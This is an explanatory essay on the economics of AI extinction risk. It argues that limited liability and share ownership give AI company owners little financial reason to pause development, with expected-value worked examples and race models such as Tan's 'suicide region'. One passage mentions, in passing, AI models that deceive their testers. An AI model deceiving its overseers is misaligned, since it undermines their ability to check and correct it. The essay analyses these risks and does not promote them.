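# Limited liability and why share ownership gives little reason to prevent extinction

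## What shareholders in AI companies own, and the two claims about their incentives

Founders, staff, investment funds and other technology firms own shares in the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, as do members of the public where the shares trade on a stock exchange. Many researchers think that future AI systems could cause human extinction, and some of the companies warn of it too. People who worry about this risk disagree about how share ownership affects it. Some hold that owners have every reason to prevent a disaster that would wipe out their investment. Others hold that the investment gives owners little reason to prevent extinction, because a share pays nothing afterward no matter what its owner did beforehand, while a decision to slow down costs the owner money if humanity survives.

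### What a share is a claim on

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid everyone it owes, including lenders, suppliers and employees. Shareholders receive this either as dividends (payments out of profit) or by selling the share to somebody who expects profits later. Nearly all of a young AI company's value lies in those later profits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. They opened at $111.50 the next day, which valued the whole company at about $2 trillion (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Buyers at that price are paying for many years of future earnings, which depend on there being customers, courts and a stock exchange.

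A *survival world* is a possible future in which people, courts and markets still exist, so that a share can pay something. The *survival value* of shares is what they are worth in such futures.

Shares usually carry both votes and a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic has done so, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. A company of the seven co-founders owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally and no right to any money. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of the directors, again through stock without economic rights. Members of the public who buy the ordinary Class A stock therefore get a claim on profits but very little say over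 how fast the company builds its next model. The founders have both votes and a financial stake, because they own stock with economic rights too. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

*Limited liability* is the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. If a court orders Anthropic to pay victims more than everything it owns, someone who paid $83 for a share loses at most $83, and the victims do not receive the full amount.

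An *externality* is a harm, such as factory smoke, that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it and are not compensated. AI Impacts, in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, applies the idea to extinction, arguing that people may well dislike the prospect of causing it, but most of the harm falls on others, so someone who stands to gain privately will take more risk than is best for society. In one of its examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that choices like this slowly hand the world's resources to badly motivated machines, and cares about that, but one lawsuit contributes very little and the saving is large.

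That client owns no shares, so limited liability has nothing to do with the case, and the externality is there all the same. It would still be there if the law made shareholders answer for every debt of their companies. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a complaint of this kind about disclosure: the company told investors at great length what could go wrong for them and said little about the risks to everybody else. ("IPO" stands for initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

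### Why staff hold shares, and what vesting means

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which saves cash and gives employees a reason to stay and to want the company to grow. Most of these awards are stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets today, so it is worth something only if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions.

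Meeting those conditions is called *vesting*. The main condition is usually time, so an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not yet vested. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest over four years of service, and they also required the company's registration for a public offering to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options at $1.30 a share when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three. At the end of 2025 he could exercise about 5.8 million, and about 8.2 million had not yet vested.

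Options and stock units together covered about 2.8 billion shares in September 2026. *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (NDTV Profit, 2026) put them at $232.5 billion at the offer price, an average of nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, though individual holdings vary. This figure does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, which is only about $5 billion in total, at an average of $2.91 a share. Because exercise prices are so low, the options behave almost exactly like shares. If the share price fell by half from $83, the average option would lose about 52% of its value.

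Employees may also be unable to sell all their vested stock immediately. *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes staged limits on sales by certain directors, officers and current or former staff. They could sell up to 10% of the covered holdings from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Some had already sold shares in a buyback of about $4.66 billion in April. But if an engineer is two years into a four-year award, a good part of her expected wealth depends on what the company will be worth two years from now, and its leaders may consult her about slowing down.

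### What a pause is, and why it should lower a share's value

A *pause* is a decision to temporarily stop training or releasing more capable models. The company keeps selling its existing models. A pause is *unilateral* if one company makes it alone, and *coordinated* if its main rivals stop too.

A unilateral pause would probably cost shareholders money. Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A leading company that paused for six months could therefore end up charging for something customers can get much more cheaply elsewhere. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025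 to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and it would owe that money even if it stopped training new models.

These figures do not measure the size of the loss. A pause would put much less than 80% of revenue at risk, because many of the customers who move to a company's newest model would have kept paying for the old one if nothing newer had come out. The company itself concedes the direction of the effect. It told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who do without them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also notes the company's admission that its success depends in large part on having the best models.

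A coordinated pause should cost each company less than pausing alone, because rivals can't pull ahead and take its customers, though it must still pay rent on its servers. This helps explain why developers who favour slowing down tend to favour doing it together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow development on its own.

### Two claims about owners' incentives

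One view is that share ownership already gives people enough reason to prevent extinction. A catastrophe that kills everyone would make shares worthless, so shareholders stand to lose everything they invested, and outside pressure could add little to that incentive. The argument extends reasoning from ordinary business, where an airline's owners lose money when its planes crash and so already want to prevent crashes. On this view, a disaster that permanently takes the share price to zero should worry owners more than anything else that could happen to the company.

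*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes an imagined reader's question about why anyone would build a machine that kills everybody, given that "If everyone dies, they die too." Critics of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have made a harsher version of this argument to its staff. They argue that no financial incentive could rationally outweigh extinction, because a few extra tens of millions of dollars are no use to a person whose civilization is gone. They conclude that anyone who professes to believe in the danger and carries on must be lying or self-deceived.

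That last step doesn't follow, because someone can believe in the danger and also believe that her own work reduces it, or that a less careful rival would build the same thing a few months later. She may be wrong about either, but that doesn't mean she is lying. The argument is also a weak defence of share ownership, because an engineer who gave away all her stock would have just as much reason to want to stay alive.

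The opposing claim rests on the same fact, that the shares are worthless if everyone dies. Because this is true whatever the holder does, extinction makes no difference when comparing decisions, and only outcomes in which people survive count. Suppose an investor's holding will be worth $1 million if the company continues and $800,000 if it pauses, provided that people survive, and nothing either way if they don't. On money alone, continuing is $200,000 better if people survive and no worse if they don't.

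A person can stand to lose everything in a disaster and still have no financial reason to act against it. For example, someone betting on a horse race may lose his stake if rain forces the organisers to abandon it. He still picks the horse he thinks will win if the race goes ahead, because no choice of horse would return his stake if it were abandoned. His choice of horse has no effect on the weather, and the claim assumes that the person's choices likewise have no effect on whether the disaster happens.

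It is unclear who first put either claim in writing. Both follow easily from what any investor knows about shares, so people could easily have reached them independently. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares present an argument close to the second claim as a cynic's reply. The cynic says developers assume that someone else will build the machine if they do not, and "they might as well get rich before they die." This reasoning is a little different because it depends on what rivals will do. It also introduces the point that a shareholder who sells in time can spend the money before the world ends. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the reply may be partly true, but warn that such simple stories often get people's psychology wrong.

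Some investors seem to consider only futures in which humanity survives. Axios, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), reported the argument that the dangers of AI are good for AI companies because governments and firms will have to buy AI to defend themselves. A handful of interviews can't show how common this attitude is. The same article found other investors who feared that talk of doom would lead the government to take a stake in AI companies.

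The question has become practical now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public and OpenAI plans to list its own in 2027. When it sold the shares, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

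Which of the two claims is closer to the truth depends on three things, the first of which is whether a pause changes the odds that everyone dies. If it does, a shareholder who supports a pause is more likely to end up in a world where the shares pay anything, so extinction has to be included in the comparison. Amodei thinks the odds can change. In a passage that Moran quotes, he wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers spent it on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. However, he was writing about a slowdown across the industry, and one company stopping alone might reduce the risk far less.

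Another is how much the pause reduces survival value, since a holder who would lose a twentieth of it faces a different choice from one who would lose half. The last is what holders care about besides money, starting with their own lives and those of their families. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he means it, he puts something ahead of the share price, and a calculation that counts only money will predict his decisions incorrectly.

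## How a pause changes the expected value of a share

The simplest version of the argument covers only money and assumes that the company's decision does not affect the risk of extinction. For example, in worlds where humanity survives, an employee's stake in an AI company might be worth $10 million if the company continues and $7 million if it pauses. The 30% fall is only an illustration.

| | People survive | Everyone dies |
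|---|---|---|
| The company continues | $10m | $0 |
| The company pauses | $7m | $0 |

The *expected value* of the stake is what it pays in each outcome times the probability of that outcome, added up over all outcomes. If the company continues, the *extinction probability*, the chance that everyone dies, is p0 and the survival value of the stake is V0. If the company pauses, these are p1 and V1. The stake pays nothing if everyone dies, so its expected value is (1 − p0)V0 if the company continues and (1 − p1)V1 if it pauses.

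### When a pause leaves the odds alone

If pausing does not change the odds, p0 and p1 are the same number, p, and a pause costs the employee

(1 − p)(V0 − V1).

At an extinction probability of 20%, her stake has an expected value of $8 million if the company continues and $5.6 million if it pauses, so the pause costs her $2.4 million. At 60%, the two values are $4 million and $2.8 million, and the pause costs $1.2 million. At 99%, it costs $30,000. The cost reaches zero only when extinction is certain, and then she has no financial preference.

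So as she grows more worried about extinction, her financial reason to oppose a pause weakens, but she never gains a financial reason to support one. The weakening could still matter if she had some other motive. If she would give up as much as $2 million of expected wealth so that workers have longer to adjust to new models, she would oppose the pause at p = 20% and support it at p = 60%. As a fraction of her expected wealth, though, the cost stays at 30% for every value of p below 100%.

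This is where the claim that owners already have reason enough to prevent extinction goes wrong. It starts from how bad extinction would be for the owner, and it is right that this is very bad: at 20% extinction costs the employee $2 million in expectation, and at 60% it costs her $6 million. But like the bettor whose race may be rained off, she can't get that money back by choosing differently, and a choice depends on the difference between the options. (Her expected loss from extinction is actually a little smaller if the company pauses, $1.4 million instead of $2 million at 20%, but only because the pause has left her with less to lose.)

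Real people dislike risk and do not simply maximise averages, but even a very cautious shareholder will choose to continue if she prefers more money to less. Continuing pays more than pausing if people survive, and the same if they don't.

Forecasters face a similar incentive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) cite a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from users of the forecasting website Metaculus. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Growiec and Prettner warn that the site's forecasts probably lean towards optimism, because "points won't matter if everybody dies." Users who predict survival earn points if they are right, but if they are wrong, they will not be alive to care about the points they lose.

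### When a pause changes the odds

The argument above fails if the employee's choice affects which column of the table she ends up in. A student who decides not to revise for an exam because revising is tedious whether she passes or fails ignores that revising makes her more likely to pass. If researchers can use a pause to make AI systems safer, an owner who ignores extinction makes the same mistake.

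A pause now pays if (1 − p1)V1 is greater than (1 − p0)V0. The gain or loss from pausing is the difference between the two, which one can rearrange as

(p0 − p1)V1 − (1 − p0)(V0 − V1).

A pause gives the owner a better chance of being in a world where the shares pay, but it also imposes the cost from the fixed-odds case. Suppose the pause cuts the extinction probability from 20% to 15%. The employee gains 5% of a $7 million stake, or $350,000, and loses $2.4 million, so she is $2.05 million worse off overall.

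How cheap would the pause have to be? The *break-even loss* is the largest fall in survival value that a given cut in extinction probability repays to a shareholder. At break-even the two expected values are equal, so V1/V0 = (1 − p0)/(1 − p1). The loss as a fraction of V0 is one minus that ratio:

break-even loss = (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1).

For a cut from 20% to 15%, this is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. The employee would gain from a pause that lowered the value of her stake by 5%, but the pause she faces lowers it by 30%.

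For any starting risk p0, the break-even loss is largest when the pause removes all of the risk (p1 = 0), and it then equals p0. An owner who puts the risk of extinction at 20% therefore can't profit from a pause that takes more than 20% off the survival value of her shares. A pause that made the employee perfectly safe would leave her with a certain $7 million, but without the pause her shares would be worth $8 million on average. With Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, the largest possible break-even loss is also between 10% and 25%.

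The size of the holding does not change the result. A founder with $10 billion has a thousand times as much to lose from extinction as the employee, but he also loses a thousand times as much from the pause. A larger stake is therefore not a reason to expect an owner to be more careful.

A pause can benefit the employee if the starting risk is very high. If the probability of extinction is 60%, continuing is worth $4 million to her. Pausing is worth the same if it lowers that probability to about 43%, and more if it lowers it further. In general, if a pause cuts the value of her stake by 30%, she breaks even only if the chance of survival rises by about 43% in relative terms. That is possible if the chance of survival starts at 40%, but not if it starts at 80%, because it would have to exceed 100%.

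| Extinction probability if the company continues | Level to which a pause costing 30% must bring it to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | No level is low enough |
| 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 86% |

An owner who thinks extinction is 90% likely needs a pause to cut that probability by only about four percentage points, while one who thinks it is 30% likely needs the pause to eliminate the risk entirely. A pessimistic enough owner could therefore favour a pause for financial reasons alone, if she also believes it would reduce the risk.

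A fall of 30% may be an overestimate, particularly if the pause is coordinated. Suppose that all the leading companies stop together for a year, nobody loses a customer, and every future profit arrives a year later. Investors prefer to have money sooner. If they discount it at 10% a year, $10 million in a year's time is worth $9.09 million now, a loss of about 9%. For an owner who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, a $10 million stake has an expected value of $9 million if the companies continue. She breaks even on the pause only if it cuts the risk to 1%. Halving the risk to 5% in a year would be a remarkable achievement, but it would still leave her about $360,000 worse off. If she starts from 20%, the pause has to cut the risk to 12%. If she starts from anything below about 9%, a one-year pause would leave her worse off even if it eliminated the risk.

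A pause costs the owner more if there are other dangers it doesn't reduce. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out. The owner would have to survive another year of that risk to collect the profits, which lowers the value of the delayed stake to about $8.91 million. The owner who starts from a 10% risk of extinction from AI would then be slightly better off without the pause, even if it removed that risk altogether. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a more general result for whole societies, in which extinction risk makes the future less certain, so people discount it more heavily and invest less in it, including in preventing extinction.

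Shares therefore give their owners no reason to prevent extinction when the odds are fixed, and a weak one when a pause improves the odds. Each percentage point of extra safety is worth 1% of the stake, or $70,000 for the employee after the pause. That could justify an inexpensive precaution. A month's delay for extra testing costs about 0.8% of the stake at the same discount rate, so an owner who puts the risk at 20% comes out ahead if the month lowers it by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point. It is doubtful that one company's delay could achieve even that, because its rivals may carry on.

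### Whether a pause really lowers the value of the shares

All of this assumes that V1 is lower than V0. If a pause made the shares more valuable in survival worlds, owners would want a pause whatever they believed about extinction, and there would be no conflict.

A pause would probably lower the value of a share, because so much revenue depends on new models and the server bills would continue. Anthropic told investors that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and raise its risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts its computing agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel.

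Fixed costs like these make the shares fall by a larger proportion than the revenue does. Suppose the employee's portion of the company's future revenue is worth $16 million and her portion of the server costs is $6 million, so her stake is worth $10 million. If a pause reduces her portion of the revenue by $3 million and the server costs stay the same, that revenue falls by 19% and her stake falls by 30%.

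Mowshowitz found another reason in the filing. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A pause in training would interrupt that work. He also reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. If the $475 billion falls due evenly over ten years, the cash alone would cover more than two and a half years of those payments, though he puts the total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. A pause of a few months seems to threaten the company's growth more than its survival, and the share price depends heavily on growth.

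Releasing a dangerous model can also be expensive. The New Republic quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that safety incidents could force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", and CBS News notes that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, says that the more immediate question for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for the company's ability to grow. Owners would still be alive to bear these losses, so a pause that prevented them could save owners more than it costs.

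The two-outcome table hides this, because it treats every world with survivors as equally good for the shares. Add a third outcome, a catastrophe that kills many people but leaves courts and markets standing. Let q be its probability and W what the stake is worth afterward, and let V now mean what the stake is worth if there is no catastrophe. The expected value becomes

(1 − p − q)V + qW.

Suppose the survivable catastrophe would bankrupt the company, so that W is zero, and the extinction probability is 20% whatever the company does. A one-year delay cuts the chance of the survivable catastrophe from 15% to 5%. Continuing gives the employee a 65% chance of $10 million, which is worth $6.5 million. Pausing gives her a 75% chance of $9.09 million, which is worth about $6.8 million. She gains some $320,000 from the pause even though the extinction risk is unchanged. If the pause instead cut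 her stake to $7 million, the same reduction in risk would leave her worse off, since a 75% chance of $7 million is worth only $5.25 million.

This is the best financial case for caution, and it probably explains a good deal of ordinary safety work. It helps prevent extinction only to the extent that the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster. Better protection for customers' data would save the company from lawsuits but do very little to prevent extinction, while finding out why a model deceives its testers might help with both.

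The three-outcome formula also shows how little owners' financial interests reflect the scale of a disaster. If W is zero, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth exactly as much to the owner as reducing the risk of bankruptcy by the same amount. A measure that turned certain extinction into a catastrophe with a billion survivors would earn her nothing if the company went bankrupt anyway.

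AI shares also do well in some bad worlds. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a sudden explosion of AI-driven growth that may kill everyone. If people survive, AI takes a larger share of the economy, and ordinary households can end up with a smaller share of total consumption. The rest goes to the owners of AI companies. Households can buy publicly traded AI stocks but not founders' stakes or shares in unlisted companies, so they cannot fully insure themselves.

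A pause that made such a future less likely could cost owners money even if it left the shares worth the same in every world. Suppose the employee sees a 20% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a world where most people lose out and her stake is worth $30 million, and a 70% chance of an ordinary future where it is worth $10 million. The stake's expected value is $10 million. If a pause cuts the chance of the $30 million world to 5% and raises the chance of the ordinary future to 75%, the expected value falls to $9 million. *Hedging the Singularity* also discusses the Stanford economist Charles Jones's point that the risk of extinction is highest with AI powerful enough to produce enormous growth. If so, the decisions that reduce extinction risk most may also give up the most profitable futures.

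### What owners lose and what everyone else loses

Suppose the owners of an AI company hold shares with a survival value of $2 trillion, the valuation that Anthropic was seeking before its share sale, according to the Los Angeles Times. One percentage point of extinction risk costs them $20 billion. (A valuation like this should already reflect whatever chance of extinction buyers have in mind, so the survival value may be somewhat higher. If buyers assumed 20%, it would be $2.5 trillion and the point would cost $25 billion.)

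To compare this with the loss to everyone else, one needs to put a price on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the figure of about $10 million per life that American government agencies rely on when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If one applies it to 8 billion people, a single percentage point of extinction risk costs

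0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million = $800 trillion.

That is 40,000 times what the owners would lose. The pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% and takes 30% off the survival value leaves the owners of the $2 trillion company $410 billion worse off in expectation. The lives it saves are worth $4,000 trillion on these figures. This leaves out what customers and patients lose when useful models arrive late. That loss could be large, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap.

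The $800 trillion is a very rough number. Values of this kind are based on what individuals will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. It doesn't follow that any of them could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, or would accept $10 million to die.

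As the risk grows, people can't afford to pay what avoiding it is worth by this measure. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which Jones notes is more than the average American produces in a year (about $85,000). He adds that the payment protects perhaps forty more years of life, so people could spread it over a decade or two. That works for Americans, but most of the world is far poorer, and the worldwide total of $800 trillion is several times what humanity produces in a year, so nobody could collect it. People's willingness to pay has to level off as they run out of money, but the compensation they would demand for accepting the risk has no such limit.

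The $800 trillion figure may be too low for two reasons. First, it treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept risks to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk to everyone, because reproduction replaces individuals but nothing replaces humanity. They cite earlier work suggesting that evolution favours a stronger aversion to risks that strike everyone together. Second, the calculation places no value on future generations. But even at only $100,000 per life, one percentage point of extinction risk would cost humanity 400 times what it costs the owners.

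Jones asks what share of national income would be worth spending, rather than treating the total as the amount to spend, because spending may not reduce the risk much. In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income each year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or spending is ineffective. He places no value on future generations in either calculation. He also says that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities."

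Growiec and Prettner ask what a *social planner* would do, an imaginary decision-maker who cares only about the welfare of humanity as a whole. In their first scenario, AI is going to take over the running of the economy, with a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove that chance.

The number depends on some generous assumptions. Consumption grows at 30% a year if people survive, the planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At that rate of growth, the remaining eighth of consumption overtakes today's level within seven years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. The published results also imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing, which makes survival look very valuable.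 With a multiple of 100 instead, the formula gives 77%.

The same planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction to get the growth in the first place, if the alternative were a world where AI never takes over and growth stays at 1.75%. Growiec and Prettner think this version of the planner is too tolerant of risk. In the version they prefer, extra consumption adds less and less to welfare, which can never rise above a fixed ceiling, and the planner accepts a risk of only 0.28%. The acceptable risk is therefore uncertain, because a modest change in one assumption alters it this much. The two versions agree much more closely that it is worth giving up a lot of consumption to reduce the risk if the technology is coming anyway. Even the more cautious planner would give up nearly all consumption to do so. A shareholder who counted only her money would accept at most a 10% fall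 in the survival value of her shares to remove the same 10% risk.

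## Why one company's pause may barely change the odds

If one AI company stops training new models, its rivals can carry on. The pause then removes at most the extinction risk that the company's own next models would have added. It may remove less, because researchers and customers who leave the company can take their skills and money to a competitor.

Suppose five companies each have a separate 4.4% chance of building something that kills everyone, so the overall probability of extinction is 20%. If one company pauses long enough to halve its chance and the other four change nothing, the overall probability falls to about 18%. If the other four hire its staff and speed up, it may fall only to 19%.

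By the break-even formula, cutting the probability of extinction from 20% to 19% makes up for a loss of about 1.2% (0.01/0.81) in what a shareholder's stake is worth if humanity survives. On a $10 million stake, that is about $123,000, roughly the cost of a seven-week delay at a 10% discount rate if no customers leave in the meantime. A coordinated pause that cut the probability to 10% would make up for a loss of about 11% (0.10/0.90), or $1.1 million, and should also cost each company less.

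An example with only two leading developers shows why companies might still not pause together. An owner's stake in either has a survival value of $10 million if both continue. A company that pauses alone loses 30% of its value and its rival gains 20%. If both pause for a year, the stake is worth $9.09 million, as in the earlier example. The probability of extinction is 20% if neither pauses, 19% if one does and 10% if both do. The expected value of the stake is then as follows.

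| | The rival continues | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The company continues | $8.00m | $9.72m |
| The company pauses | $5.67m | $8.18m |

Owners of both companies would prefer a joint pause to a race. But whatever the rival does, each company's owners make more money if their own company continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause would not be enough, because whoever broke it would gain $1.54 million. The companies would need an enforceable agreement. Owners also do only slightly better under a joint pause than in a race, and they would gain nothing from the pause if it cut the risk to 12% instead of 10%.

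An agreement among American companies might not be enough either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments face a similar choice between safety and speed, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

### The suicide region

The owners in this example count only money. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that people who also feared the catastrophe itself would behave no better in a race. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same payoffs could describe two companies.

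The player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe, which costs each player D. The other player, the follower, wins nothing in the simplest version but suffers the same catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are therefore

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

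follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose that the AGI is worth $400 billion, costs $100 billion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being aligned.

| | Ruin costs each player $2tn | Ruin costs each player $4tn |
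|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −$180bn | −$580bn |
| Let the rival deploy | −$400bn | −$800bn |
| Advantage of deploying first | $220bn | $220bn |

Deploying has a negative expected value in both columns. A player with no rival would not deploy the AGI and would have a payoff of zero. A player who believes that the rival is about to deploy will deploy first, because an expected loss of $180 billion is better than a loss of $400 billion. Doubling the cost of ruin makes both options worse by the same amount, so the choice does not change.

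If ruin costs $2 trillion, a player with no rival would deploy only if the AGI were worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or $625 billion. In the race, players deploy once it is worth more than I/π, or $125 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. If ruin costs $4 trillion, the region stretches from $125 billion to $1,125 billion, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

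Economists usually think of uncertainty as a reason to delay an irreversible investment. The option to wait is valuable because the investor may learn something that saves her from an expensive mistake. Waiting can also help in Tan's model, where the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose another year would raise it from 80% to 83%. If both players wait, each one's expected loss from ruin falls by $60 billion. If only one waits, the extra year achieves nothing, because the other still deploys at 80% and its mistakes can ruin both.

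These players lose D in a catastrophe. Shareholders who care only about money correspond to D = 0, and they would deploy at the same point, $125 billion. AI executives may care a great deal about losing their lives and families and still race if they think their own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe, so their personal stake is not enough to answer the shareholder argument.

The model's result depends mostly on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan compares leading with following at the moment when somebody deploys, and leaves the value of the option to wait to future research. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back too, waiting might mean that neither player deploys and neither loses anything. In the example above, waiting is then the better choice if that chance is above 55%. If ruin would cost $4 trillion, the chance only has to be above about 28%. The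 size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once one player's restraint might lead the other to hold back. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the expected cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

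The winner-takes-all assumption also fits companies less well than rival superpowers. Today, when a competitor releases a better model, a company loses only some of its customers. If the follower kept 40% of the prize, the players in the example would not race unless the AGI was worth at least $625 billion.

### Why the liability comes to twice the cost of ruin

In Tan's model, a social planner counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each player, and deploys the AGI only if πV is greater than I + 2(1 − π)D. In the example, the AGI would have to be worth more than $1,125 billion.

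A regulator could bring the race into line with the planner's condition by charging only the leader an extra sum P if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. This charge does not cancel out of the leader's decision, because the follower never pays it. The leader now deploys when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)P, which is the same as the planner's condition if P = 2D. P has to cover both players' losses because the leader would also suffer its own loss D if the rival deployed, so that loss has no effect on its decision. If ruin costs each player $2 trillion, P is $4 trillion.

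Nobody could collect this money after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand it over before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. This does not quite match the formula, in which the leader pays only if the AGI is misaligned. If the leader always loses the money for an uncertified deployment, $800 billion would deter it as well as a 20% chance of losing $4 trillion. Tan concedes that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still narrow the suicide region. The planner also counts only the two players' losses, so if the players are companies, the $4 trillion leaves out everyone who doesn't own one.

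### What each company adds to the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

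If the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, each chooses a safety level s of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%; with five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. With the enmity back at 1, if the two teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

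In the same example, suppose one of the two teams takes every precaution and the other stays at 0.5. The careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. The careful team's expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. If both teams took every precaution, there would be no disasters and each would expect 0.5.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. When asked why, in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda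 gives much the same reason as Tan: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

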